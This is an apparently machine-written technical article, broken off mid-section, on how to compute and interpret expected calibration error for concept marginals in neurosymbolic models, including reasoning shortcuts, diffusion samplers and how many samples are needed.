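# Expected calibration error for concept probabilities estimated by sampling

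## Concepts, marginal probabilities and expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the frequencies with which its predictions are right. If a model makes a thousand predictions at 70%, its calibration error at that level is zero when 700 of them are right and 20 percentage points when only 500 are. Machine-learning researchers first used ECE on classifiers, which sort an input into one of several classes, and later also computed it for concepts. A concept is a discrete, human-readable property of an input, such as which digit an image shows or whether a street scene contains a red light.

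Some models cannot compute the probability of a concept exactly, so their users estimate it by drawing samples from the model. The expected calibration error (ECE) then has sampling error from both the model's draws and the limited number of test cases.

### Neurosymbolic predictors

Many models with explicit concepts are neurosymbolic predictors, which extract concepts with a neural network and derive the output label from them with a symbolic program. The network, called the concept extractor, maps an input x to a probability distribution p(c | x), where the concept vector c contains one value for every concept. The program φ maps each concept vector to a label. It can be a traffic rule, an addition or a search algorithm. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a path-planning task in which the network estimates a weight for crossing each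 cell of a map and Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight.

Since the network returns a distribution and not a single concept vector, the predictor has to add up probabilities. The probability of a label y is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · 1[φ(c) = y]

where the sum runs over all concept vectors. The term 1[φ(c) = y] equals 1 when the program turns c into y and 0 otherwise, so the sum collects the probability of every concept vector that leads to y and drops the rest.

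*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a driving task. The input is a dashcam image, the concepts are a green light, a red light and a pedestrian, and the rule is that the car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network assigns probability 0.9 to the red light and 0.2 to the pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The probability that both are absent is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

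The sum has eight terms for three yes-or-no concepts and over a million for twenty, and no efficient method is known for computing it in the worst case. Programmers can often, but not always, rewrite the sum in a much more compact form, a technique called knowledge compilation.

The training data for these models usually contains inputs and final labels but no concept labels because, as Marconato and colleagues point out, annotating every concept in every input is expensive. A dashcam archive might record whether the driver stopped, but somebody would have to go through the frames to mark each pedestrian and each light. The concepts are therefore latent variables. Training raises the probability of the correct final label and influences the concepts only through their effect on that label.

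### Two digits and a swap

Van Krieken and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each showing a 0 or a 1. The two concepts are the two digits. The program returns 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A training example is the pair of images and this output.

If the extractor learns to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, all four possible pairs keep their correct output. It reads a 0 and a 1 as a 1 and a 0, which still differ, and two zeros as two ones, which are still equal. The swapped extractor therefore fits the data perfectly, just as the correct one does, and more examples of the same kind would never distinguish them.

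The swap is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong mapping from inputs to concepts that still yields correct output labels. Shortcuts can arise even when nothing is wrong with the data or the rules. In the driving task, a network that systematically mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should, because the rule treats the two alike. Training on every possible combination of lights and pedestrians would not help. Marconato and colleagues add that a shortcut does no harm if the only goal is correct labels under the same rules.

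The harm comes when someone reuses the concepts or reads them as an explanation. Their example is an autonomous ambulance whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency. If it uses the extractor that confuses pedestrians with red lights, it will drive on in an emergency when there are people in the road.

Label accuracy cannot expose a shortcut, so one fallback is to require shortcut awareness, which means that the model gives low confidence to the concepts that the training data and rules leave ambiguous, and high confidence to the rest. For a pair of images showing 0 and 1, such a model would divide its probability between the correct reading and the swapped one. An even split is natural because nothing in the data favours either. A user could then see which concepts need checking, or pay for labels on just those.

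### Joint distribution and marginals

Describing what such a model outputs requires the joint distribution, which is the probability the model gives to each complete combination of concept values. The two-digit task has four combinations. The table shows four possible joint distributions for one input, a pair of images showing a 0 followed by a 1.

| First digit | Second digit | Program's output | Correct reader | Swapped reader | Shortcut-aware model | Two coin flips |
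|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The correct output here is 1, and its probability is the sum of the two middle rows. The correct reader, the swapped reader and the shortcut-aware model all give it probability 1, and the coin flips give it 0.5.

A marginal is the probability of one concept's value, summed over all values of the other concepts. The marginal probability that the first digit is a 1 is the sum of the last two rows, which is 0 for the correct reader, 1 for the swapped reader, and 0.5 for both the shortcut-aware model and the coin flips. The shortcut-aware model and the coin flips also have the same marginals for the second digit, so any score that uses only marginals is the same for both, even though their joint distributions differ.

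Most neurosymbolic predictors cannot represent the shortcut-aware column because they assume that the model's concepts are statistically independent given the input (the independence assumption). The joint probability is then the product of the marginals, so a network with twenty yes-or-no concepts outputs twenty numbers instead of a probability for each of about a million combinations. The assumption also makes inference faster.

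In the two-digit task, let a be the probability that the first digit is a 1 and b the probability that the second is. Under independence, the probability that the digits are equal is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). To give the correct output full probability, the model has to make this sum zero. Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero, which leaves a = 0 with b = 1, or a = 1 with b = 0. A model that fits the training data must therefore be certain of either the correct reading or the swapped one.

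*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. A model that treats concepts as independent satisfies a logical constraint with probability 1 only if it is certain about some concepts whose values alone guarantee the constraint. The paper's example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps cannot both be on. Under independence, the probability of obeying this rule is 1 − p(red) × p(green), which equals 1 only if the model gives one of the lamps a probability of 0, though the image may contain no evidence that this lamp is off.

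Conditioning an independent distribution on the rule can make it more flexible. For example, if each lamp has a probability of one half, excluding the forbidden case leaves three equally likely cases. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this arithmetic, but argue that training optimises the unconditioned distribution and that the training loss pushes that distribution towards certainty.

Assuming independence makes calibration easier to check, because the marginals are simply the network's outputs. A model that drops the assumption can represent the shortcut-aware column, but its marginals are sums over all the other concepts, which are often too large to compute.

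### Calibration and the ECE formula

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it using confidence, the probability a model gives to the value it predicts: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that for every p between 0 and 1, predictions made with confidence p are right with probability p. A concept prediction is right if it matches the concept's true value, so checking calibration requires concept labels on a set of test cases, even if the training data had none.

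The true calibration error is the average distance between confidence and the probability of being right at that confidence. It is the natural measure of miscalibration, but we cannot compute it directly from a finite test set because confidence varies continuously. A test set may contain only one prediction with a confidence of 0.8137, and we cannot estimate how often predictions at that confidence are right from a single right or wrong result.

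The usual remedy is to group predictions with similar confidence. ECE sorts n labelled test cases into M bins of equal width and computes

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of cases whose confidence falls in bin m, and |Bₘ| is the number of those cases. Their accuracy, acc(Bₘ), is the share that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The difference between the two is the bin's calibration gap. Its absolute value is used so that overconfidence and underconfidence both count as error. The factor |Bₘ| / n weights each gap by the share of test cases in the bin. A score of 0 means accuracy matches average confidence in every bin.

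Some authors use ECE to mean the unbinned quantity. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) defines ECE as an expectation and treats binning as a way of estimating it. Using two names is less confusing, with ECE for the binned number and true calibration error for the quantity it estimates.

The following ten predictions are invented. Each concerns one concept that is either 0 or 1.

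| Case | Predicted value | Confidence | True value | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | no |
| 7 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | yes |

The more likely of two values has a probability of at least one half, so two bins are enough, one from 0.5 to 0.75 and one from 0.75 to 1. The lower bin holds cases 1 to 4. Their average confidence is 0.60 and three of the four are right, an accuracy of 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. The upper bin holds the other six. Their average confidence is 0.90 and four are right, an accuracy of about 0.67, so the gap is about 0.23. Weighting the gaps by 4/10 and 6/10 gives 0.06 + 0.14, an ECE of 0.20.

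With a single bin for all ten cases, the score would drop to 0.08, the difference between the average confidence of 0.78 and the accuracy of 0.70. It would drop because the underconfidence in the lower half of the table cancels part of the overconfidence in the upper half. The score therefore depends on the choice of bins, and the binned score also has biases.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

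The idea of comparing stated probabilities with frequencies bin by bin comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) sorts 85 rain forecasts into five bands of probability and lists how often it rained in each. It rained no more than half the time in any band, even the top one, which ran from 0.80 to 1.00, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. The article is best known for a different measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome.

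In 1965 the US weather service began to issue rain probabilities to the public nationwide, according to the review *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, and that produced a great many forecasts to check. Dickey (1967), in *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, scored 43 stations in the western United States on their first full year. One of his measures, which he called "Average Deviation", takes the difference between forecast probability and observed rain frequency in each probability category, weights it by the number of forecasts in the category, and divides the sum by the total number of forecasts. This is in effect the ECE formula, almost half a century before machine learning gave it that name. (Dickey does not spell out that the differences count without their sign, but the measure would make little sense otherwise.)

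Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Meteorologists still use a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against forecast probability, with perfectly reliable forecasts on the diagonal. The diagram on the *Probability Verification* page of NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, has ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide.

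Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the name in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). They needed to measure how wrong an existing classifier's probabilities were before and after they corrected them. They divided the reliability diagram into ten bins and defined ECE as the weighted average gap across the bins, and maximum calibration error as the largest gap in any bin. Later papers usually cite their *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which gives the formula for any number of bins and again uses ten. In one of their simulations, a classifier that was right in 99% of cases still had an ECE of 0.14, so accuracy alone was not enough to judge its probabilities. Their correction reduced the ECE to 0.00 with no loss of accuracy.

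Guo and colleagues applied ECE to deep neural networks and to problems with many classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a newer 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. They also found that ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

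The finding, which was based mainly on ECE, drew attention to calibration. By 2021, when *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* appeared, ECE was the common way to quantify miscalibration. The term is still not always used in the same way. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (2022), Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues take the first "E" to mean "empirical" or "estimated", and they weight each bin by its width instead of by the number of cases in it.

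### Which probabilities go into the bins

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht worked with two classes and binned the probability of the positive class, whether or not the classifier predicted it. Guo and colleagues binned only the confidence in the predicted class. Either method can be used for concepts, and the two can give different calibration errors for the same model.

We can also bin the ten predictions in the table by the probability that the concept is 1. When the model predicted 0, this probability is one minus the confidence. The values therefore spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, which takes four bins of the same width as before.

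| Probability of value 1 | Cases | Average probability | Share that are 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The weighted average of the gaps is 0.30, compared with 0.20 when scoring the predicted value. The model gives the value 1 too much probability, so it is overconfident when it predicts 1 and underconfident when it predicts 0. These errors can offset each other in bins that contain both kinds of prediction. For a two-valued concept with matching bins, scoring by value never gives a lower calibration error than scoring the prediction, because it splits each bin in two, so fewer errors can cancel.

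With more than two values, the comparison can go the other way. For example, a digit reader might always put 0.9 on one of ten digits and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine. If it is right 60% of the time, with all digits equally common and its mistakes spread evenly, its ECE is 0.30 when scored on its predicted value. When each value is scored separately and the results are averaged, its ECE is only 0.06, because nine out of ten of the binned probabilities are close to zero and miss by about 3 percentage points. Dickey noticed the same effect in the rain forecasts, and warned that the low average deviations came from the large number of forecasts at 10% or less and did not represent the higher categories.

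When a model has several concepts, the evaluator can compute an ECE for each concept and average the results, or pool the predictions for all concepts into one set of bins. Suppose a driving model makes all its predictions with a confidence of 0.8, and is right about red lights 90% of the time and about pedestrians 70% of the time, over equal numbers of cases. Each concept has an ECE of 0.10, so the average is also 0.10. The pooled predictions are right 80% of the time, which matches their confidence, so the pooled ECE is zero. Anyone relying on the pedestrian predictions would want the average ECE rather than the pooled one, and preferably the ECE for pedestrians alone.

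## How the score is computed when marginals must be sampled

Every version of ECE described so far starts from a marginal for each concept. If a model treats its concepts as independent, the network outputs these marginals directly, so they don't need to be estimated.

An average of several such models also has exact marginals, because the marginal of the average is the average of the marginals. If five models give a red light probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, their average gives it exactly 0.6. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train a group of concept extractors one after another, reward each new one for disagreeing with the earlier ones about the concepts, and average their joint distributions with equal weights. In the two-digit task, the group might consist of the correct reader and the swapped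 reader. Each is certain of its own reading, so their average gives each reading probability 0.5, which is the shortcut-aware column that no single independent model can produce.

BEARS used 5 extractors for tasks with digits and coloured shapes, and 20 for BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts. The same paper compares BEARS with two methods that do sample. One switches off random neurons at prediction time, and the other draws network weights from a normal distribution around the trained ones. Both average over 30 sampled networks, so their marginals have sampling error. But each sampled network contributes a probability, such as 0.8, which is more informative than a single yes or no.

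Exact marginals require a lot of computation when a model generates its concepts one after another, each depending on the ones before. If the order is fixed, the network outputs the first concept's marginal directly, but the marginal of the 21st yes-or-no concept is a sum over about a million combinations of the previous 20.

### How a diffusion model generates concepts

The neurosymbolic diffusion model of van Krieken and colleagues works in this step-by-step way, but in random order. Each draw starts with every concept masked, meaning its value is replaced by a placeholder. The sampler picks a masked concept at random, and the network uses the image and the concepts revealed so far to compute a probability for each of that concept's possible values. The sampler draws a value from these probabilities, writes it into the concept vector and repeats with another masked concept. The vector is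 complete after one step per concept.

Suppose an image pair shows a 0 and a 1, and the network gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1 while both are masked. Once the sampler reveals the first digit, the network can give probability 1 to the other value for the second. Half the draws are then (0, 1) and half are (1, 0).

At each step, the network treats the remaining masked concepts as independent. The dependence between concepts comes from feeding revealed values back into the network. In their introduction to reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues say the main reason for this design is scalability, because each step can use existing inference methods for independent concepts.

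The training data contains no concept values, so the training procedure draws a concept vector that at least approximately fits the known label, masks part of it, and trains the network to restore that part. Two other loss terms reward the model for predicting correct labels and for spreading its probability over all the concept vectors that fit the label.

### Why the marginals have no simple formula

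With two digits, each 0 or 1, the marginal is still short enough to write down. Let a be the network's probability that the first digit is a 1 when both digits are masked, and b the same for the second digit. Let a₀ and a₁ be its probability that the first digit is a 1 once the second has come out as 0 or as 1. The sampler reveals the first digit first in half of all draws, so

p(first digit is 1) = ½ · a + ½ · [(1 − b) · a₀ + b · a₁]

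For example, if a = b = 0.5, a₀ = 0.9 and a₁ = 0.3, the marginal is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55.

The network's output when everything is masked, a, which is 0.50 here, is not a reliable substitute for this calculation. The two numbers would agree if the network's outputs at different steps were all consistent with one joint distribution, but training does not guarantee this.

The formula grows quickly with the number of concepts. In BDD-OIA, each of the 21 concepts can be present, absent or masked, so there are 3²¹ partly revealed vectors, or over ten billion. The network may give different probabilities for each one, so computing all the marginals exactly would take that many network outputs per image. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore estimate the marginals by sampling.

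Small tasks don't require sampling. For two digits with ten possible values each, computing exact marginals takes only 21 network outputs: one with both digits masked, ten with the first revealed, and ten with the second revealed. Van Krieken and colleagues could have done this for their two-digit tasks, but they used sampling for all the tasks on which they report ECE.

### From draws to a score

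The full calculation has five steps:

1. Run the sampler L times on each test input, starting from a fully masked vector each time. This gives L complete concept vectors per input.
2. For each concept, count how many of the L vectors contain each value.
3. Divide the counts by L to get the sampled marginals.
4. Choose a predicted value for each concept, and take its sampled marginal as the confidence.
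5. Bin the confidences, compare them with the concept labels and compute ECE as for exact marginals.

Van Krieken and colleagues describe the first three steps and cite Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht for ECE itself. Their description of the metric omits the number of bins.

The draws in step 1 must depend only on the input. The model also has a second sampler, used in training, which favours concept vectors that fit the correct label. Using it for evaluation would leak that label into the marginals.

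Van Krieken and colleagues set L to 1000 for every task on which they report ECE. For two other tasks, adding long numbers and finding the minimum-weight path across a map, they used L = 8. Those tasks need the draws only for majority voting. The program turns each of the eight concept vectors into a label, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. Eight draws may be enough to find a clear winner, but marginals estimated from them can only be multiples of 0.125.

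Computing time is another reason to keep L small for voting. In path planning, each vote requires a run of Dijkstra's algorithm on a map of up to 900 cells, and van Krieken and colleagues report that this quickly becomes the main bottleneck on large maps. Concept ECE does not involve the program, so each extra draw requires only network evaluations. On the BDD-OIA test set of about 4,500 images, 1000 draws of 21 steps each still require about 95 million evaluations, although the network for this task is small, with a single hidden layer.

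The paper reports no test of other values of L for ECE. It says it uses the higher number to make the estimate more accurate, and it treats L as a setting that depends on the available computing power. Judging whether 1000 draws are enough requires calculating the sampling error.

### An example with ten draws

Suppose a driving model has three concepts (a red light, a pedestrian and a stopped car ahead) and a rule that the car must stop if any of them is present. Suppose also that the sampler produces ten draws for one image, which shows a red light but no pedestrian or stopped car.

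| Red light | Pedestrian | Stopped car | Number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | absent | 4 |
| absent | present | absent | 3 |
| absent | absent | present | 3 |

The red light appears in 4 of the 10 draws, so its sampled marginal is 0.4. The pedestrian and the stopped car each have a sampled marginal of 0.3.

Step 4 of the procedure can now use either of two voting rules. The first predicts the most frequent value of each concept separately. Each of the three concepts is absent in most draws, so this rule predicts an empty road. The second predicts the most frequent whole vector, which is a red light with no pedestrian and no stopped car.

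| Concept | True value | Most frequent value | Confidence | Value in most frequent vector | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | present | absent | 0.6 | present | 0.4 |
| Pedestrian | absent | absent | 0.7 | absent | 0.7 |
| Stopped car | absent | absent | 0.7 | absent | 0.7 |

For the red light, the first rule makes a wrong prediction with confidence 0.6, and the second makes a right prediction with confidence 0.4. These go into different bins. The first rule can't produce a confidence below one half for a yes-or-no concept, but 0.4 is correct for the second rule's prediction because the model gives the predicted value that probability. Pairing this prediction with the larger marginal of 0.6 would be a mistake, since that is the probability of the opposite value.

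The evaluator then repeats this for the other test images, puts all the confidences in their bins, and computes the gaps. Small conventions can affect the result. With ten draws and ten equal-width bins, every sampled marginal falls exactly on a bin edge, and the code has to assign it to one side. With an even number of draws, two values can tie for most frequent.

### How much the voting rule matters

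In the example, all ten draws imply stopping, but the first rule predicts an empty road, for which the program returns "go". Choosing each concept separately can produce a combination the model never generated.

Van Krieken and colleagues measured this effect on two digit-addition tasks, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, whose training data contains only some pairs of digits. Their usual method runs the program on every draw and takes the most frequent label. With this method, one variant of their model got 99% of sums right in both tasks on test pairs of the kinds seen in training. When they instead chose each digit separately and ran the program on the chosen digits, accuracy fell to 60% on MNIST-Half and 25% on MNIST-Even-Odd. They attribute the drop to strong statistical dependence between the two digits in these data sets.

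On new pairs of digits, choosing each digit separately worked better than taking the most frequent pair. In another variant of the model, it raised sum accuracy on MNIST-Half from 11% to 44% and digit accuracy from 57% to 70%. The gain in digit accuracy was an exception, as the most frequent pair usually did slightly better on digits in the other comparisons.

Van Krieken and colleagues used the most frequent whole vector to compute the concept accuracies in their main results on the digit tasks. They computed ECE from marginals, but did not state in the paper which predictions they scored in the bins. The instructions released with their code, *neurosymbolic-diffusion* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), list commands for running the experiments but do not answer this question, so a reader has to check the scoring function. If they scored each concept's most frequent value, the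 reported accuracy and ECE describe different sets of predictions, and a reader cannot combine them to work out how overconfident the model is.

The ECE function in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, takes the predicted labels as a separate input from the model's scores, so it can be used with either voting rule. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the rules by binning the probability of each value, whether or not the model predicts it. The red light in the example would then enter the calculation as a probability of 0.4 for something that is present, under both rules.

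Errors in metric code can go unnoticed. When van Krieken and colleagues compared their model with earlier ones on BDD-OIA, they found bugs in the metric code of both BEARS and RSBench, a benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts. They recomputed the earlier models' scores.

### Pooling or averaging the concepts

The evaluator also has to decide whether to pool the concepts or average their separate scores. In the digit tasks of the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues put the predictions for both digits into one set of bins because the same network reads both. They do the same for objects in the task with coloured shapes. For BDD-OIA, they compute an ECE for each concept and take the plain average. Van Krieken and colleagues also average over concepts on BDD-OIA.

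Pooling makes sense for a shared network because a digit's position should not affect how well the network classifies it. It also doubles the number of cases. The MNIST-Half test set in the BEARS paper has 420 pairs of the kinds seen in training, which give 840 digit predictions.

However, pooling by network still ignores a more important difference between digits, which is whether the training sums determine their values. The training sums in MNIST-Half are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two determine 0 and 1, but the other two allow shortcuts, such as reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which still gives sums of 5 and 6. A model with this shortcut could be perfectly calibrated on 0 and 1 and badly overconfident on the rest, and the pooled score would fall in between. Computing ECE separately for each predicted digit is a better remedy than computing it for each true digit, which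 the user does not know.

Plain averaging has a different drawback because it weights all 21 concepts in BDD-OIA equally, so a poor score on pedestrians contributes only 1/21 of its value to the average.

### Samplers that take too few steps

Revealing one concept at a time is slow when there are many concepts. The faster method in van Krieken et al. uses a fixed number of steps, T. At each step, the network generates values for all masked concepts at once, and the sampler keeps a random selection and masks the rest again. Concepts revealed in the same step cannot influence each other.

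This can change the marginals. In van Krieken and colleagues' schedule, each concept is equally likely to appear at any of the T steps, so two concepts appear at the same step with probability 1/T. In the earlier numerical example, the first digit is a 1 with probability 0.50 when the digits appear at the same step and, as before, 0.55 when they appear at different steps. The marginal is therefore 0.55 − 0.05/T, which is 0.50 with one step, 0.525 with two and about 0.544 with eight.

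Increasing L does not remove this difference. With T = 2, a million draws would give a very precise estimate of 0.525, which is still 0.025 below the marginal of the one-at-a-time sampler.

Sampling in few steps can also distort the joint distribution without changing the marginals. With a single step, the shortcut-aware model for two digits becomes the two coin flips, which have the same marginals and therefore the same ECE.

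The published ECE results do not have this problem. Van Krieken and colleagues reveal concepts one at a time whenever T is at least the number of concepts, and they set T to 8 for the two-digit tasks and to 22 for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA. They generally recommend only that T be at least the square root of the number of concepts. For BDD-OIA, that would allow five steps, each revealing about four concepts.

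On the largest path-planning maps, the sampler used 20 steps for 900 cells, or 45 cells per step on average. The reported results for that task include only path accuracy. Concept ECE measured there would evaluate the marginals of the 20-step sampler. Those are the right marginals to evaluate if the model will also use 20 steps in deployment, but the result would be less informative about the same network with a slower sampler.

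## Mathematical analysis: how many model draws are enough

The 1,000 draws that van Krieken and colleagues used may be generous or barely enough, depending on the probabilities the model gives. If a calibrated model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 50 draws keep the sampling error in ECE below one percentage point. If the model gives two values the same probability, as a shortcut-aware model should when a concept is ambiguous, keeping the error that low takes about 1,600 draws.

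### The error in one marginal

Suppose the model's exact marginal for a red light is p. Each draw contains a red light with probability p, independently of the other draws. The sampled marginal p̂, the share of draws with a red light, is therefore right on average, and its typical distance from p is the standard error

√(p(1 − p) / L)

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 17.7 percentage points for L = 8 draws and 1.6 points for L = 1000. Halving it takes four times as many draws. The error shrinks as the model becomes more certain. At p = 0.99, 1000 draws give a standard error of 0.3 points, and at p = 1 every draw is the same, so the error is zero.

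By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an estimate from L draws misses p by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2Lt²), for any p. For a margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, we set t = 0.05 and require this bound to be at most 0.05, which gives L ≥ ln(40) / 0.005, or 738 draws. A margin of 1 point requires 18,445 draws. To cover all 21 concepts of a BDD-OIA image at once, we can divide the allowed 5% failure probability evenly among them, which raises the requirement for the 5-point margin from 738 draws to 1,347.

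The guarantee is conservative. Under the usual normal approximation, estimating a probability to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 draws when p = 0.5, and fewer for any other p. Both figures matter when someone reads a single marginal, for example to decide whether a pedestrian prediction needs checking. ECE averages over many cases, so much of the sampling error cancels.

### What averaging leaves behind

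If we could sort test cases into bins by their exact marginals, nearly all of the sampling error would cancel within each bin. With L = 8 and 400 cases in a bin, the average confidence would typically be off by less than one percentage point. But the evaluator has only the sampled marginals to sort by. Some cases land in the top bin because their draws overshot, and some land in the bottom bin because their draws undershot. The top bin then looks overconfident even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

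We can work out the size of this effect exactly in one case. Take a yes-or-no concept and a perfectly calibrated model whose exact marginals are spread uniformly over the range from 0 to 1. For one input, k of the L draws contain the concept. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of the exact marginal p, given k, is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, and its mean is (k + 1) / (L + 2). Since the model is calibrated, that mean is also how often the concept is present among inputs with k positive draws. The sampled marginal is k/L, so the gap is

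|k/L − (k + 1)/(L + 2)| = |2k − L| / (L(L + 2))

With eight draws, the gaps are as follows.

| Positive draws | Sampled marginal | How often the concept is present | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.70 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.075 |
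| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

When all eight draws agree that the concept is present, it is absent one time in ten. Every value of k from 0 to L is equally likely in this example, so the average gap is the plain average of the last column, 0.056. For any even L it comes to

1 / (2(L + 1))

which is 5.6 points at L = 8, 0.5 at L = 100 and 0.05 at L = 1000. This is the unbinned error with unlimited test cases. Binning the confidence in the predicted value gives the same number whatever the bins, because every gap is then either zero or an overconfidence, so none of them cancel.

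The error in the ECE here falls in proportion to 1/L, much faster than the standard error of a single marginal. At 100 draws, a marginal of 0.5 has a standard error of 5 points, but the ECE is off by only half a point. This is because the exact marginals vary widely, so very little of the difference between two sampled marginals is noise. The gap equals 2/(L + 2) times the distance of the sampled marginal from one half, and at L = 100 that factor is about 2%.

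A model whose exact marginals lie close together does worse. If the marginals follow a bell-shaped beta distribution centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the factor at L = 100 is one half. A sampled marginal of 0.60 then corresponds to a real frequency of 0.55.

### Ties between two values

The extreme case is a concept for which the model gives two values exactly 50% each on every input. Suppose the model is calibrated, so each value is right half the time. The evaluator predicts whichever value occurs more often in the draws and takes its share as the confidence. That share is never below one half and usually above it. For even L its average is

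½ + ½ · C(L, L/2) / 2ᴸ ≈ ½ + 1/√(2πL)

where C(L, L/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the draws. Expected confidence is 63.7% at L = 8, 54.0% at L = 100 and 51.3% at L = 1000. The prediction is still right only 50% of the time, so the whole excess appears in the score as overconfidence that the model does not have.

| Draws per input | Largest standard error of one marginal | ECE, exact marginals uniform | ECE, two values tied |
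|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.7 points | 5.6 points | 13.7 points |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 1000 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

Both ECE columns describe perfectly calibrated models, which would score zero with exact marginals.

Ties would be a curiosity for an ordinary classifier, but shortcut-aware models, such as those that Marconato and colleagues aimed for with BEARS, produce them by design. Sampling therefore adds the most error to the models that behave as intended. A model that is certain of the swapped reading has no sampling error, since all its draws agree. (It has a terrible ECE for other reasons.)

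This matters when a table compares models with exact marginals to models with sampled ones. The BEARS ensembles have exact marginals, so a tie does not worsen their score. A diffusion model with the same marginals would have an ECE up to 1.3 points higher on a yes-or-no concept at L = 1000, and up to 13.7 points higher at L = 8. Van Krieken and colleagues recommend at least eight draws for majority voting, but that minimum should not be applied to calibration.

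Part of the tie error comes from the bins and is easy to avoid. If we score the probability of the value 1 instead of the confidence in the predicted value, the sampled marginals of a tied concept scatter evenly around 0.5. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, so deviations above and below it fall into different bins and cannot cancel. With 15 bins, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and holds most of the deviations on both sides. At L = 1000, this reduces the error from 1.3 points to about 0.1. More bins do not help when scoring the predicted value, because all the deviations are in the same direction.

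### Choosing on some draws and measuring on others

The inflation in a tie arises because the same draws are used to choose the value and to measure its frequency. This is an example of the winner's curse. The value that appears most often probably did so partly by chance, so its measured frequency is probably too high. One remedy is to choose the value with one set of draws and measure its frequency in another.

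*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses both methods for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Its framework, Sem-ECE, draws many answers to each question and uses another language model to group them by meaning. The confidence in an answer is the share of draws in its group. Mathematically, a question is a concept and each group of equivalent answers is one of its values, so the results also apply to sampled marginals.

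Their same-sample estimator, the usual one, is the share of draws in the largest group. On average, it is at least as high as their target, the true probability of the model's most likely answer. The held-out estimator picks the largest group in one block of draws and measures that group's share in a separate block. This share is an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, but the chosen answer is sometimes not the most likely one, so on average the held-out estimator falls below the target.

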